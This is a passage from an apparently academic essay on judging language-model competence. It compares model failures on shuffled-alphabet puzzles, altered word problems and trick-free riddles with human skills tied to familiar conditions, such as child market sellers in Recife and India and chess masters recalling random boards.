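| Move the first letter back | 16 | 0 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 | 0 |
| Sort | 6 | 6 |
| Fix the sequence | 0 | 16 |

Nine of the failures came from puzzles in which GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on. In all nine, it didn't use code to measure the step and wrongly took it to be one place. It did use code to measure the step in the only puzzle of this type that it solved. Ten puzzles are a small sample, but they suggest that GPT-4 could apply a rule correctly when it had the right positions to work from.

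The published version of the reply, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), added controls. GPT-4 without the ability to run code solved 21.7 per cent of the puzzles. The version that could run code solved 22.5 per cent when told not to, so the gain came from running code and not from another difference between the versions. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped a little, but much less than running code did. GPT-4 was also very bad at identifying how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, and was right only 10.8 per cent of the time when they were at most two places apart.

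GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter but rarely say how far apart two letters were. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because they used different alphabets and different versions of GPT-4. They also require different skills. A model can name the letter after t by finding t in the list and copying what follows it, but to work out that n is one step after t, it has to compare two positions. Solving the puzzle takes both skills, because the solver must recognise the step in the example and then repeat it elsewhere.

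Lewis and Mitchell were not persuaded, because a solver doesn't need to know that p is the 21st letter to solve the puzzle above. The solver only needs to understand what "next" means in the new order, which is what they designed the variants to test. They add that code helped less with fixing and sorting, where turning letters into numbers is less useful. That is true, but 16 of the 20 wrong answers on fixing followed another valid rule, so those answers are poor evidence that GPT-4 couldn't find a rule at all.

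Lewis and Mitchell's second objection is stronger and comes from a different task in Webb and colleagues' original study, digit matrices, where the solver fills in a missing entry in a three-by-three grid of numbers. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated that part of the study with another model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the original effects. In the original study, the missing entry was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77. Moving the gap adds no obvious need to count, and GPT-4 correctly said where the gap was in all nine trials of a check.

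A defender could suggest that the model lacks another helper skill here, the ability to go back and fill in an earlier gap. When the gap comes last, the answer is the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict. This explanation may be right, but a defender can think up a missing helper skill after almost any failure, so each such explanation needs its own test.

### Competence and performance

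For such cases, cognitive scientists have a standard distinction between performance and competence, which they usually trace to the linguist Noam Chomsky's work in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats in an exam can perform well without competence, while one who knows the material may panic and perform badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses that a single test, whether passed or failed, doesn't establish whether a system has a capacity.

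Competence in this sense is close to what Sosa calls the seat, while performance is what happens in a particular attempt. But Sosa asks for suitable conditions, not ideal ones, and a driver whose skill worked only in ideal conditions would be a poor driver. If we idealise the conditions enough, we can excuse almost any failure as a mere failure of performance.

Millière and Rathkopf set a limit by asking whether the extra demand is conceptually independent of the capacity under test. They cite Hu and Frank, who tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. One test asked a model which of two sentences is better English, which requires an explicit judgment about language. The other compared the probabilities the model gave to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", which requires no such judgment. Models often did better on the second test. A model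 can be sensitive to grammar without being good at answering questions about it, so the first test adds a demand that is independent of grammatical sensitivity.

They think counting may play the same part in the shuffled alphabet. People also have to keep track of how many steps to take, but they can look back at the list, so counting hardly slows them down. The same demand can therefore be trivial for one solver and hard for another, and treating people and models equally may require giving them different tests.

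Counting positions seems independent of analogy, since someone can be good at seeing that two situations share a pattern and bad at counting. But recognising that n is "the next one" after t is harder to set aside as a helper skill, because the solver can't see the pattern in b f z t and b f z n without it. The ordinary puzzle requires this too, but a model can have the order of the ordinary alphabet stored in its weights, whereas it has to read the new order from the prompt. The variant therefore adds the task of reading an unfamiliar order, and whether that belongs to analogical reasoning depends on how broadly we define the competence. Failure on a new list counts directly against the claim that a model can make analogies about any ordered list, but it may have another cause if the claim is that the model can find a rule and apply it to new material.

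### Testing the parts separately

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, came closest to separating these possibilities. They gave 62 adults, 42 children aged 7 to 9, and four models short puzzles that used the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

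| Group or model | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the ordinary alphabet and much worse with symbols. To find out why, the researchers tested the helper skill separately by giving each model the list and asking for the letter or symbol one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did well with both alphabets and badly with symbols. Its puzzle scores followed the same pattern, so a missing helper skill could explain most of its decline.

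It can't explain Claude's decline, because Claude did well at naming neighbours in all three lists. Its most common mistake on the puzzles was to apply only one of the rules a puzzle required, for example repeating a letter without also moving it forward. Stevenson and colleagues note that children make this kind of mistake when a problem gives them too much to handle at once. The models had to answer within ten tokens, so Claude may have had both skills but lacked the room to write out the steps needed to combine them. In Sosa's terms, that would be a problem of shape, and the obvious thing to try would be giving the model more tokens to reason in.

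The researchers also tested each rule on its own. All four models could apply a repetition rule, such as doubling the last symbol, in every list. Repetition doesn't depend on the order of the list, so this is close to a test of analogy without the helper skill. The models inferred the rule from one example and applied it to unfamiliar material. They began to struggle with rules about which symbol comes before another, or two places after it. Repetition is a very simple rule, but this result favours Webb and colleagues' side of the dispute.

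Stevenson and colleagues read the results less favourably. They think the models lack an idea of an alphabet as an ordered sequence that is flexible enough to apply to any list. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, similarly attributes the failures in shuffled alphabets to how models retrieve and abstract what they know. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) give some evidence for this from inside the models in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*. They found an internal representation of concepts such as "antonym" that stayed the same when the format of the question changed, but found no such representation for "previous" and "next".

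A model can also find the rule and still fail to produce the correct letter, even in the ordinary alphabet. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports tests on puzzles such as b c d becoming a c d. After two examples, a Gemma model always got the unchanged last letter right, but got the changed first letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time. It seems to have learned which part of the string to leave unchanged but struggled to work out the preceding letter of the alphabet.

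A better control would supply the helper skill and leave the rule for the model to find. The prompt could list every neighbouring pair in the shuffled alphabet, such as y after x and l after y. The list contains no numbers, so it would avoid Lewis and Mitchell's objection about arithmetic, and it wouldn't reveal whether the puzzle calls for moving a letter, removing one or sorting. If the model's accuracy rose to its level in the ordinary alphabet, its earlier failures would have come from difficulty reading the shuffled alphabet. If it still failed after showing that it could use the pairs, the problem would lie in finding the rule or in combining the steps. A larger reasoning budget could then help distinguish the two.

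These experiments all used models from 2024 or earlier, and Lewis and Mitchell excluded models trained to reason at length, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. The same control would still work on them.

### Credit for an answer found with code

In one puzzle from the reply by Webb and colleagues, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote a program to look up the positions of the letters in the first two strings, which were 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, counting from zero. GPT-4 then wrote that the last letter had moved forward two places. Its second program moved f the same distance, to t, giving the correct answer, k w b t.

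The published reply describes the code as only converting letters into positions. In this example the code also found the final letter, but GPT-4 had already worked out the rule and written it into the program, so running the code supplied accurate positions but no ideas about the puzzle. A carpenter who is bad at judging lengths by eye can use a tape measure and still earn credit for the cabinet, though not for judging lengths. Similarly, GPT-4 seems to deserve credit for finding the rule but not for counting.

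One could object that the code turned the shuffled puzzle back into a familiar one. Numbers are probably the most common ordered sequence in a model's training data, so seeing that 15 has become 17 hardly tests analogy in a strange alphabet. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 converted this one without being told to. Both points seem right. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 could reason directly about the new order, but choosing a useful way to restate a problem is a valuable skill. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a general method just because people wouldn't use it, and this one works for any list of letters.

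Whether the code tool is part of GPT-4's situation depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the model, the tool is part of its situation, like the carpenter's tape. GPT-4's weights are the same with or without the tool, so failing without it is weak evidence against a competence at finding rules. But the model alone still can't solve most shuffled puzzles. If the agent is the model and tool together, that system has the competence to solve many of them, including the counting, and taking away the tool would remove part of the agent.

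Neither description is enough to defend the original claim about GPT-3. GPT-3 had different weights from GPT-4 and could not run code, so GPT-4's success is only indirect evidence about how GPT-3 solved the ordinary puzzles. Hodel and West quote Webb and colleagues acknowledging during peer review that GPT-3 might have been trained on other letter-string problems, since a number of web pages discuss them. Some of GPT-3's correct answers may therefore have come from remembered examples, and we can't tell how many from GPT-4's skill with code.

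## Word problems with one condition changed

Remembered answers are easier to detect in school word problems, because the experimenter knows which answer to look for. In a familiar kind of problem, a boat travels at 15 km/h in still water, and the current runs at 3 km/h. The boat sails downstream from A to B in 8 hours. How long does it take to return? The boat moves at 18 km/h downstream, so the distance is 144 km. It moves at 12 km/h against the current, so the return takes 12 hours.

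If the boat instead *drifts* from A to B in 8 hours, it moves only as fast as the water and covers 24 km, so the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still answered 12 hours, because it added the current's 3 km/h to the boat's 15 km/h as if the boat had been sailing. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) open *Recitation over Reasoning* with this pair of problems and call the error recitation, which means giving the solution to a well-known problem in reply to one that only resembles it.

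### The RoR-Bench pairs

Yan and colleagues built a Chinese-language test called RoR-Bench from such pairs. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles from the internet, mostly brain teasers and children's reasoning problems, and altered each one under three rules. The new version had to require a different method, have only one reasonable answer, and look as much like the original as possible. They could not change only the numbers, because models handle such changes well. At least one of six moderators then checked each pair. The test has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs with pictures.

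The researchers gave the text problems to models from early 2025, five times each, and had GPT-4o compare the answers with the correct ones. The last column of the table comes from a second run, in which they assured the models in the prompt that the problems were correct and asked for a literal reading.

| Model | Original (%) | Changed (%) | Loss in percentage points | Changed, with guarantee (%) |
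|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 63.8 | 26.3 |
| o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 56.2 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 54.3 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 26.8 | 50.5 | 35.4 |

The paper's headline loss of 60 per cent is therefore in percentage points. The relative losses are larger, at 65 per cent of the original score for o1 and 74 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

Some of the changed problems have no solution, such as one that asks which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows. o1 got 14 per cent of these right and DeepSeek-R1 got 3 per cent. But only 32 of the 158 changed problems have no solution. The published figures imply that o1 solved about 34 per cent of the others and DeepSeek-R1 about 28 per cent, so the unsolvable problems explain only a small part of the loss.

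Even with five attempts at each, o1 failed to solve 57 per cent of the changed problems. Extended reasoning, which had greatly helped GPT-5 with legal chess moves, did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet here. The model scored 25.1 per cent with it and 26.8 per cent without.

These scores count all wrong answers together, so they don't show how many repeated the familiar solution. Yan and colleagues infer this repetition from how far scores fell and from examples such as the boat problem.

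### Copied answers, familiar methods and slips

Suppose two models fail the drifting-boat problem. One answers 12 hours. The other answers 1.6 hours because it correctly calculated that the boat drifted 24 km but then divided by 15 without accounting for the current on the way back.

The first model gave the answer it would have given if the boat had been sailing, so there is no sign that the word "drifts" affected its answer. That casts some doubt on its success with the original problem too. The second model made a slip, like DeepSeek-V3's one wrong digit in base 5, which shows only that it sometimes makes careless errors. A model that often fails through slips may therefore deserve more credit than one that rarely fails but always does so by repeating the familiar answer.

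But an answer of 12 hours doesn't prove that the model remembered the number 12. o1 wrote out its calculation, so it may have applied the usual method to the numbers in front of it. An experimenter could find out by changing the numbers along with the verb. Suppose the boat travels at 20 km/h in still water, the current runs at 4 km/h, and the boat drifts for 6 hours. The possible answers now come apart:

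| Answer | How a model would reach it |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | Repeating the answer to the original problem |
| 9 hours | Treating the boat as sailing: 24 × 6 = 144 km, then 144 ÷ 16 |
| 1.5 hours | Treating the boat as drifting: 4 × 6 = 24 km, then 24 ÷ 16 |

A model that answers 9 hours can solve ordinary boat problems with any numbers, which is a real but narrow skill. It resembles Gemma, which added correctly in base 10 when the task called for base 8. A model that answers 12 hours shows no sign of even that skill.

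Outright copying of the original answer seems fairly rare, at least in one large test of open models. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid one number in each problem, supplied the original answer as a fact, and asked for the hidden number. The models gave the original answer between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent of the time, depending on the set of problems. The rate was 5.7 per cent for a cruder version that left the old question beside the new one, which could confuse any reader.

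Even these few cases are hard to interpret, because the reversed problem contains the original answer and a model could have copied it from there. Zhao and colleagues suspect memorization, partly because the rate was higher for older problem sets, which are more likely to have been in the training data. They call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

In a more striking example, the model reached the correct answer to the reversed problem, −1. It then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, which is a sensible objection, and "corrected" its answer by claiming that 100 − |−1| is 20. Since 20 was the answer to the original problem, it is hard to believe that this was an ordinary subtraction error.

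*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a more drastic test that removed the question and left only the facts. Some models still gave the original answer to many of the problems, with the same reasoning as before. The paper takes this as a sign of memorised solutions. That may be right, but the missing question is sometimes easy to guess. If a problem mentions two cars driving towards each other from cities 300 km apart, most people would assume it asks when they meet. The test would be more convincing if the facts could lead to several questions.

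### False rules in place of true ones

An experimenter can also change a rule of mathematics instead of a detail of the story. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with two small Qwen models that they had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to competition problems. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite some of the test problems so that each stated a false rule, and they accepted an answer only if it followed that rule. Accuracy fell from 74.80 to 41.20 per cent for the larger model, which has about seven billion weights, and from 64.20 to 36.00 per cent for the smaller one, which has about three billion.

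One problem redefines the order of operations so that addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The model has to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) when x is 0. Under the usual order, the top and bottom are both −2, so the answer is 1. Under the new order, the top becomes 3 × (0 − 2), or −6, and the answer is 3, but the model answered 1. In another problem, the stated rule for counting the divisors of 12 was to add 3 and 2, but the model multiplied them as usual and answered 6.

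Chen and colleagues go too far in calling this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. The larger model got 41 per cent of the altered problems right under a marking rule that required it to apply the false premise, so it could clearly do so some of the time. The example about the order of operations is also debatable, since 3x normally stands for a single quantity and a person might hesitate to split it up. The three worked examples also do not show how many of the other errors were of the same kind. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from faulty problems, although three doctoral students who checked a sample of 50 judged about 95 per cent solvable.

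*MatheMagic* (2025) had models infer altered rules of arithmetic from examples, and counted the errors that would have been correct answers under the ordinary rules. Even the larger models made more of these errors than chance would explain.

The smallest model gave the most ordinary answers when it had 32 examples, but it also made the fewest formatting errors then. The examples may have raised the count only by making more of its answers readable.

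### Misprints and charitable correction

A more generous explanation for these errors is that the model took the changed wording for a typing mistake. People do mistype problems, and a helpful assistant will often do best to answer the question they meant to ask. Expecting familiar text has the same effect in ciphers, where GPT-4 turned "of their owl" into "of their own". If o1 understood "drifts" but took it for a mistake, it misjudged what the user wanted, and its error would cast no doubt on its understanding of boats and currents.

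How plausible this is depends on the problem. In one RoR-Bench pair, two cars drive towards each other in one version and apart in the other, and both versions ask how many hours they will take to meet. The question makes little sense if the cars are driving apart, so a reader has good reason to suspect a misprint. The drifting boat problem makes sense and still uses every number, so a reader has no such reason. Even when a correction is reasonable, a good assistant would mention it.

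Yan and colleagues added the guarantee to the prompt to test this explanation. Taken at face value, the resulting gains suggest that charitable correction accounts for only about a fifth of o1's loss and 6 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. When the prompt also included the original problem and its solution as an example, o1 scored 49.4 per cent, still far below its score on the originals.

But the guarantee also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9 to 44.4 per cent, because the model began to read them too strictly. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it replied that the problem had not defined fairness.

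A model that treats a problem's wording as a mistake may do the same with a statement that the wording is intended. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle that resembled the Tower of Hanoi, in which discs are moved between pegs, but stated that it was not that puzzle. A reasoning model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

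To exclude misreadings, Jang and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each solution reflected the changed condition, and they calculated accuracy only for the solutions that did. On 80 altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B's solutions with long reasoning reflected the condition 96 per cent of the time, but only 38 per cent of those solutions were correct. With long reasoning turned off, 84 per cent reflected the condition, and 74 per cent of those were correct.

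So the model noticed the change more often when it reasoned at length, but was less likely to act on it. In one puzzle about a pair of "permanently infertile" rabbits, a reasoning model decided they must be only temporarily infertile, which turned the puzzle into the famous one about a growing rabbit population. Long reasoning didn't always have this effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved about 70 per cent of the puzzles it had grasped, with or without it.

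Misreading can't explain a failure when the model has stated the condition correctly. Charitable correction is harder to distinguish from recitation, even when the model writes that it suspects a misprint. The suspicion may lead to the familiar solution, or the model may already be set to give that solution and produce the suspicion to justify it, much as another model produced the false subtraction to get back to 20.

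Asking for two answers would help, one to the problem as written and one to the problem the user probably meant. The experimenter could also give a reason for the odd condition, such as an engine failure that left the boat drifting, which would make a misprint very unlikely. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Model restates the condition | Model gives two answers | Problem explains the drifting |
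|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | "The boat sails" | 12 hours for both | Improves if the extra words get its attention |
| Charitable correction | "The boat drifts" | 2 hours as written, 12 as meant | Answers 2 hours |
| Recitation | Either | 12 hours as written | Still answers 12 hours |

The columns would be informative in combination, though no single one is decisive. Yan and colleagues report results that hint at what might happen. o1 detected the change when the problem used both "floating" and "drifting", but not when it used only one of them. Two words are harder to overlook than one and less likely to be a misprint, so this fits either of the first two explanations. With the cars, o1 failed even when the problem stated that the eastern car drove east and the western car drove west. That looks more like recitation, although the wording still implied that the cars would meet.

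### Riddles with the trick removed

Stronger models from 2026 make similar errors on riddles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from each of 30 riddles taken from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, which requires no trick to explain.

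The tests covered nine models, with extended reasoning turned off. The figures below for accuracy, and for how often each model looked for a trick where there was none, are estimates that account for differences in riddle difficulty.

| Model | Riddles solved (%) | Altered versions solved (%) | Looked for a trick in altered versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 | 77.8 |
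| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 | 3.4 |

Across all nine models, 91 per cent of the errors on altered versions came from looking for a trick. This shows more about how the models failed than a plain score would, but it doesn't show that they repeated the old answer, since a model can also invent a new trick. A question ending in "How is this possible?" invites a clever answer, which may partly excuse the models, but 100 people who answered samples of the same questions still got 80.5 per cent of the altered versions right.

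Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether memory was involved. They gave each model the first 40 per cent of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. For each standard deviation increase in how closely a model reproduced the riddle, its odds of solving that riddle rose by 43 per cent and its odds of solving the altered version fell by 24 per cent. This links remembering a particular riddle to failing on its variant, which a drop in average scores can't show.

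However, models that have memorised a riddle don't always make this error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini rarely gave a trick answer when the riddle had no trick. It may well have memorised the riddle in which the cowboy's horse is called Sunday, but it could still answer correctly when the cowboy simply left on Monday.

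## People whose skills depend on familiar conditions

The people who tried the altered riddles got most of them right, but people can also lose a skill when its usual conditions change. We often still give them credit for what they do in the usual conditions, so their cases help us decide what standard a model should meet.

### Selling coconuts in Recife

In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) studied four boys and a girl who sold goods at markets and on street corners in Recife, Brazil. The children were 9 to 15 years old and had one to eight years of schooling. Interviewers posed as customers and asked what various purchases would cost. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal pencil-and-paper test based on the questions from the stall.

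At the stall, the children answered 98.2 per cent of 63 questions correctly. On the formal test of 99 questions, they answered 73.7 per cent of the word problems and 36.8 per cent of the bare sums correctly. The formal test always came second, so any practice effect should have raised these scores.

The children used different methods in the two settings. At the stall they worked in their heads, usually by repeated addition. A boy of about 12, asked the price of ten coconuts at 35 each, went from 105 for three to 210 for six, 315 for nine and 350 for ten, without using the rule of adding a zero to multiply by ten. On paper, the children tried to follow school routines and often confused the routine for addition with the one for multiplication.

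*Street math and diglossia* (Souag, 2017) quotes an example from the study in which a girl priced three coconuts at 40 cruzeiros each by counting "40, 80, 120". When she was later given 40 × 3 in the formal test, she answered 70, explaining that you lower the zero and that 4 and 3 is 7. Two coconuts cost 80, so counting the same way would have shown her that 70 was too low, but Souag points out that the children didn't check their written answers this way.

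### Markets and schools in India

Five children are too few to support a general conclusion. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling.

In Kolkata, undercover buyers asked 201 child sellers for odd quantities, so that the children were unlikely to have memorised the prices. For example, 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kg of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram cost 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, so the change from a 200-rupee note is 163 rupees. In each of three purchases, at least 95 per cent of the children were right by their second try, and most used no paper.

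The same children then did school exercises. Only 54 per cent could subtract two-digit numbers, and 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. When the researchers read similar problems aloud, the scores were 43 per cent for subtraction and 3 per cent for division, so difficulty with written numerals can't be the main reason for the low scores.

In Delhi, the researchers compared 400 sellers with 200 schoolchildren of similar age, who pretended to sell plastic goods in a classroom. The table shows the percentage who succeeded, which for the sales includes those who succeeded on a second try.

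| Task | Sellers | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales (real for sellers, pretend for schoolchildren) | 96, 99, 97 | 63, 51, 69 |
| Imagined sales, average of five | 76 | 96 |
| Subtraction exercises | 51 | 76 |
| Division exercises | 15 | 56 |

A sale counted as correct if the price was accurate, allowing for the rounding customary in these markets. This rule was generous, since both 30 and 40 rupees counted as correct when the exact price was 35.5, but it applied to both groups.

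The schoolchildren did better than the sellers on imagined sales, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between market skills and school skills. They had pen and paper and no time limit, and most wrote out their calculations. Their methods were slow, with some working out 24 × 8 by adding eight 24s, and the average child wrote about 102 numbers on the test sheets. In the pretend market they could also write and take their time, but they did much worse. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the sales involved too many separate steps for these methods, though they can't rule out that the game itself distracted the children.

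In a further study, the researchers took away the paper and set a time limit for the pretend sales. Only 10 per cent of the schoolchildren then gave the right change, while 85 per cent of sellers got both the price and the change right in real sales. The researchers also asked both groups aloud how much a boy with 200 rupees would have left after buying 450 g of peas at 100 rupees a kilogram and 200 g of tomatoes at 90 rupees a kilogram. Without paper, 36 per cent of the sellers and 1 per cent of the schoolchildren gave the right answer, 137 rupees, at the first attempt. The schoolchildren had learned to calculate on paper, so the 1 per cent is a poor measure of how well they could calculate with paper.

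The sellers may have done poorly at division because they had never learned it in any setting. Selling mostly requires multiplying, adding and subtracting, and Carraher and colleagues note that street sellers in Recife needed division much less often. Subtraction is a better comparison because giving change requires it, and the gap was still large. For addition and multiplication, the gap was small. When the researchers used the same numbers with and without a concrete setting, the sellers got 72 per cent right with it and 64 per cent without.

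Banerjee and colleagues think that the sellers did badly on abstract problems because they fell back on school methods they had never mastered. Nerves and low motivation don't seem to explain the failures. Encouraging the sellers, or starting with market problems, lowered their reported stress but did not improve their subtraction. Schoolchildren randomly chosen to earn tokens for gifts did no better than the rest.

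### What the sellers earn credit for

A seller who hands back the right change has succeeded through her own skill, which makes her answer apt in Sosa's terms. She is unlikely to have relied on remembered prices, because the quantities were unusual, and in Delhi only 2 per cent of sellers had help at the stall. Failing at written division the same afternoon doesn't make her answer less apt, because she didn't use written division to get it.

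Her skill is calculating in trade, and it extends beyond the goods on her stall. When the Delhi sellers imagined selling their usual goods at the usual price, 96 per cent were right. With a new price, 88 per cent were right. The figure fell to 69 per cent when the researchers added a second item, and to 61 per cent when both goods were sold in unfamiliar units. Because the sellers' competence weakens gradually, it has no sharp boundary, but it is clearly more than knowing the price of potatoes and less than a general ability to do arithmetic.

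The coconut seller reached her price of 120 by repeated addition and her written answer of 70 by a garbled school routine. The written mistake is therefore good evidence that she hadn't learned the school routine, but almost no evidence about whether her price was luck. Repeated addition would have worked on the written sum too, but she didn't use it, apparently because the sum looked like schoolwork. The Delhi sellers showed a similar tendency. Only 4 per cent of them used pen and paper for an imagined sale of their own goods, compared with 58 per cent for oral sums with no concrete setting.

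Street and school mathematics aren't always so separate. *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, a study of Brazilian children who sold sweets, found that sellers who attended school used their street mathematics on school problems and a limited part of their school mathematics in selling.

### Chess masters and random boards

The classic example of an expert skill that depends on familiar material comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares instead, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done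 on real positions.

Their explanation is that a master sees a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks. Anyone's short-term memory holds only about five items, but if each item is a group of four or five pieces, a master can remember 20 or more. Random boards contain few familiar groups, so a master has to remember the pieces more or less one at a time.

The master's skill depended on the kinds of pattern that occur in games, not just on his memory of particular games. In a second set of nine real positions, he recognised four almost at once. He placed 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in those four and 79 per cent in the other five.

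Later work corrected the claim that the advantage vanishes completely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments that used random boards and found that the strongest group remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own study, which had only one player at each level. For each extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players, players remembered about one more piece on a random board, compared with about five more on a board from a game. Most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect such a small difference on random boards reliably.

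Gobet and Simon found no sign that masters were just guessing more often. They think masters have a small advantage on random boards mainly because a few familiar groups of pieces turn up by chance, and masters know more groups. Their computer simulations support this. Masters may also know the board itself better, including which squares are a knight's move apart.

*Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found the same pattern in other fields, including music and programming. Experts recalled scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that researchers may not have published.

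In another paper, Gobet and Simon report that recall gets worse when a chess position is replaced by its mirror image, and they infer that each of a master's chunks is a pattern of pieces on particular squares. This is a narrower skill than one might expect from someone who understands how the pieces work together.

The random boards showed psychologists that the master's skill was remembering positions of the kind that arise in play. Without that test, one might have credited the master with an exceptional memory in general, or at least for anything on a chessboard. Psychologists still did not call the master's recall of 16 pieces a fluke. The narrower skill is impressive and takes years to acquire.

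This result doesn't excuse language models that make illegal moves on random boards. Chase and Simon tested memory, which can reasonably depend on familiar patterns, but the rules of movement are the same on every board. A master who remembers only a few pieces from a random board after five seconds can almost certainly still say where each bishop may go when the board is in view, though these experiments didn't test that.

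### How far the comparison with models goes

Researchers have fairly direct evidence of how the sellers reached correct answers. The coconut seller counted aloud before she gave her price. When Banerjee and colleagues asked sellers in Delhi how they had solved imagined sales at ordinary prices, 44 per cent described rounding a number or splitting it up, such as working out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus another 43. People's accounts of their own thinking aren't always reliable, but a method like this also explains how the children could price quantities they had probably never sold.

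It is harder to find out what method a model used. GPT-4's correct base-10 sums with two-digit numbers are weak evidence by themselves, because only 8,100 such sums exist and its training text could easily have included them all. Its success with four-digit numbers is better evidence, because there are 81 million such sums and GPT-4 got most of a sample right when asked to work in steps. Memory of particular sums can't plausibly explain that, so in this respect GPT-4 is much like a seller who can price an unusual quantity of onions.

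By the rough test of how little effort it takes to restore a competence, GPT-4 did better than the child sellers, although one might expect people to recover a skill more quickly with help. Banerjee and colleagues gave some sellers a hint that put an abstract sum into a concrete setting, and others a hint about rounding. Neither hint had a measurable effect on accuracy. GPT-4, by contrast, improved greatly in base 9 after sixteen worked examples.

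But a brief hint is much less help than sixteen solved sums, and proper teaching might have worked. Sellers who were still at school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, although children who stay at school may differ in other ways. The help also didn't last for GPT-4, whereas a child who learns to subtract on paper can still do it a week later.

### Whether people only need more time

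Wu and colleagues consider the objection that people would also do worse in unfamiliar conditions. They accept that this may be true when time is short, but suggest that people needn't do worse if they have plenty of time to reason and revise. On this view, which relies on the distinction between competence and performance, people have the general competence and sometimes lack only the time to use it.

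This is plausible for base 9, since an adult with enough time could write out the addition table and check each sum. But Wu and colleagues offer the claim about people as a hypothesis. They support it with research on how people reason about causes and imagine alternatives, which is not closely related to adding in an unusual base.

The market studies are a reason not to accept, for every skill, Wu and colleagues' view that people have a general competence and need only time. The Delhi schoolchildren had paper and unlimited time in the first pretend market, yet on average about 40 per cent of them failed each sale. For other skills, the evidence supports Wu and colleagues. For example, shuffling the alphabet hardly affected people's performance on simple letter-string puzzles. The question therefore has to be answered separately for each skill, and the answer may differ between an adult and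 a child.

The same allowance should apply to models. Wu and colleagues concede that their tests may not have given the models enough room to work. They reply that the worked examples could count as extra room, and that a gap remained even with them. But sixteen examples give a model more information and don't necessarily let it reason for longer or check its answer. GPT-5 made illegal moves on random boards much less often when it could reason for longer, which is the kind of improvement that Wu and colleagues expect from people.

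If adults were bad at base-9 addition even with paper and plenty of time, that would be a reason to describe their competence more narrowly too, as we already do for the sellers. It wouldn't justify crediting GPT-4 with addition in general. Wu and colleagues make the related point that models needn't copy human intelligence, and that how people behave is largely separate from what we want models to be able to do.

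## Which conditions a competence may be tied to

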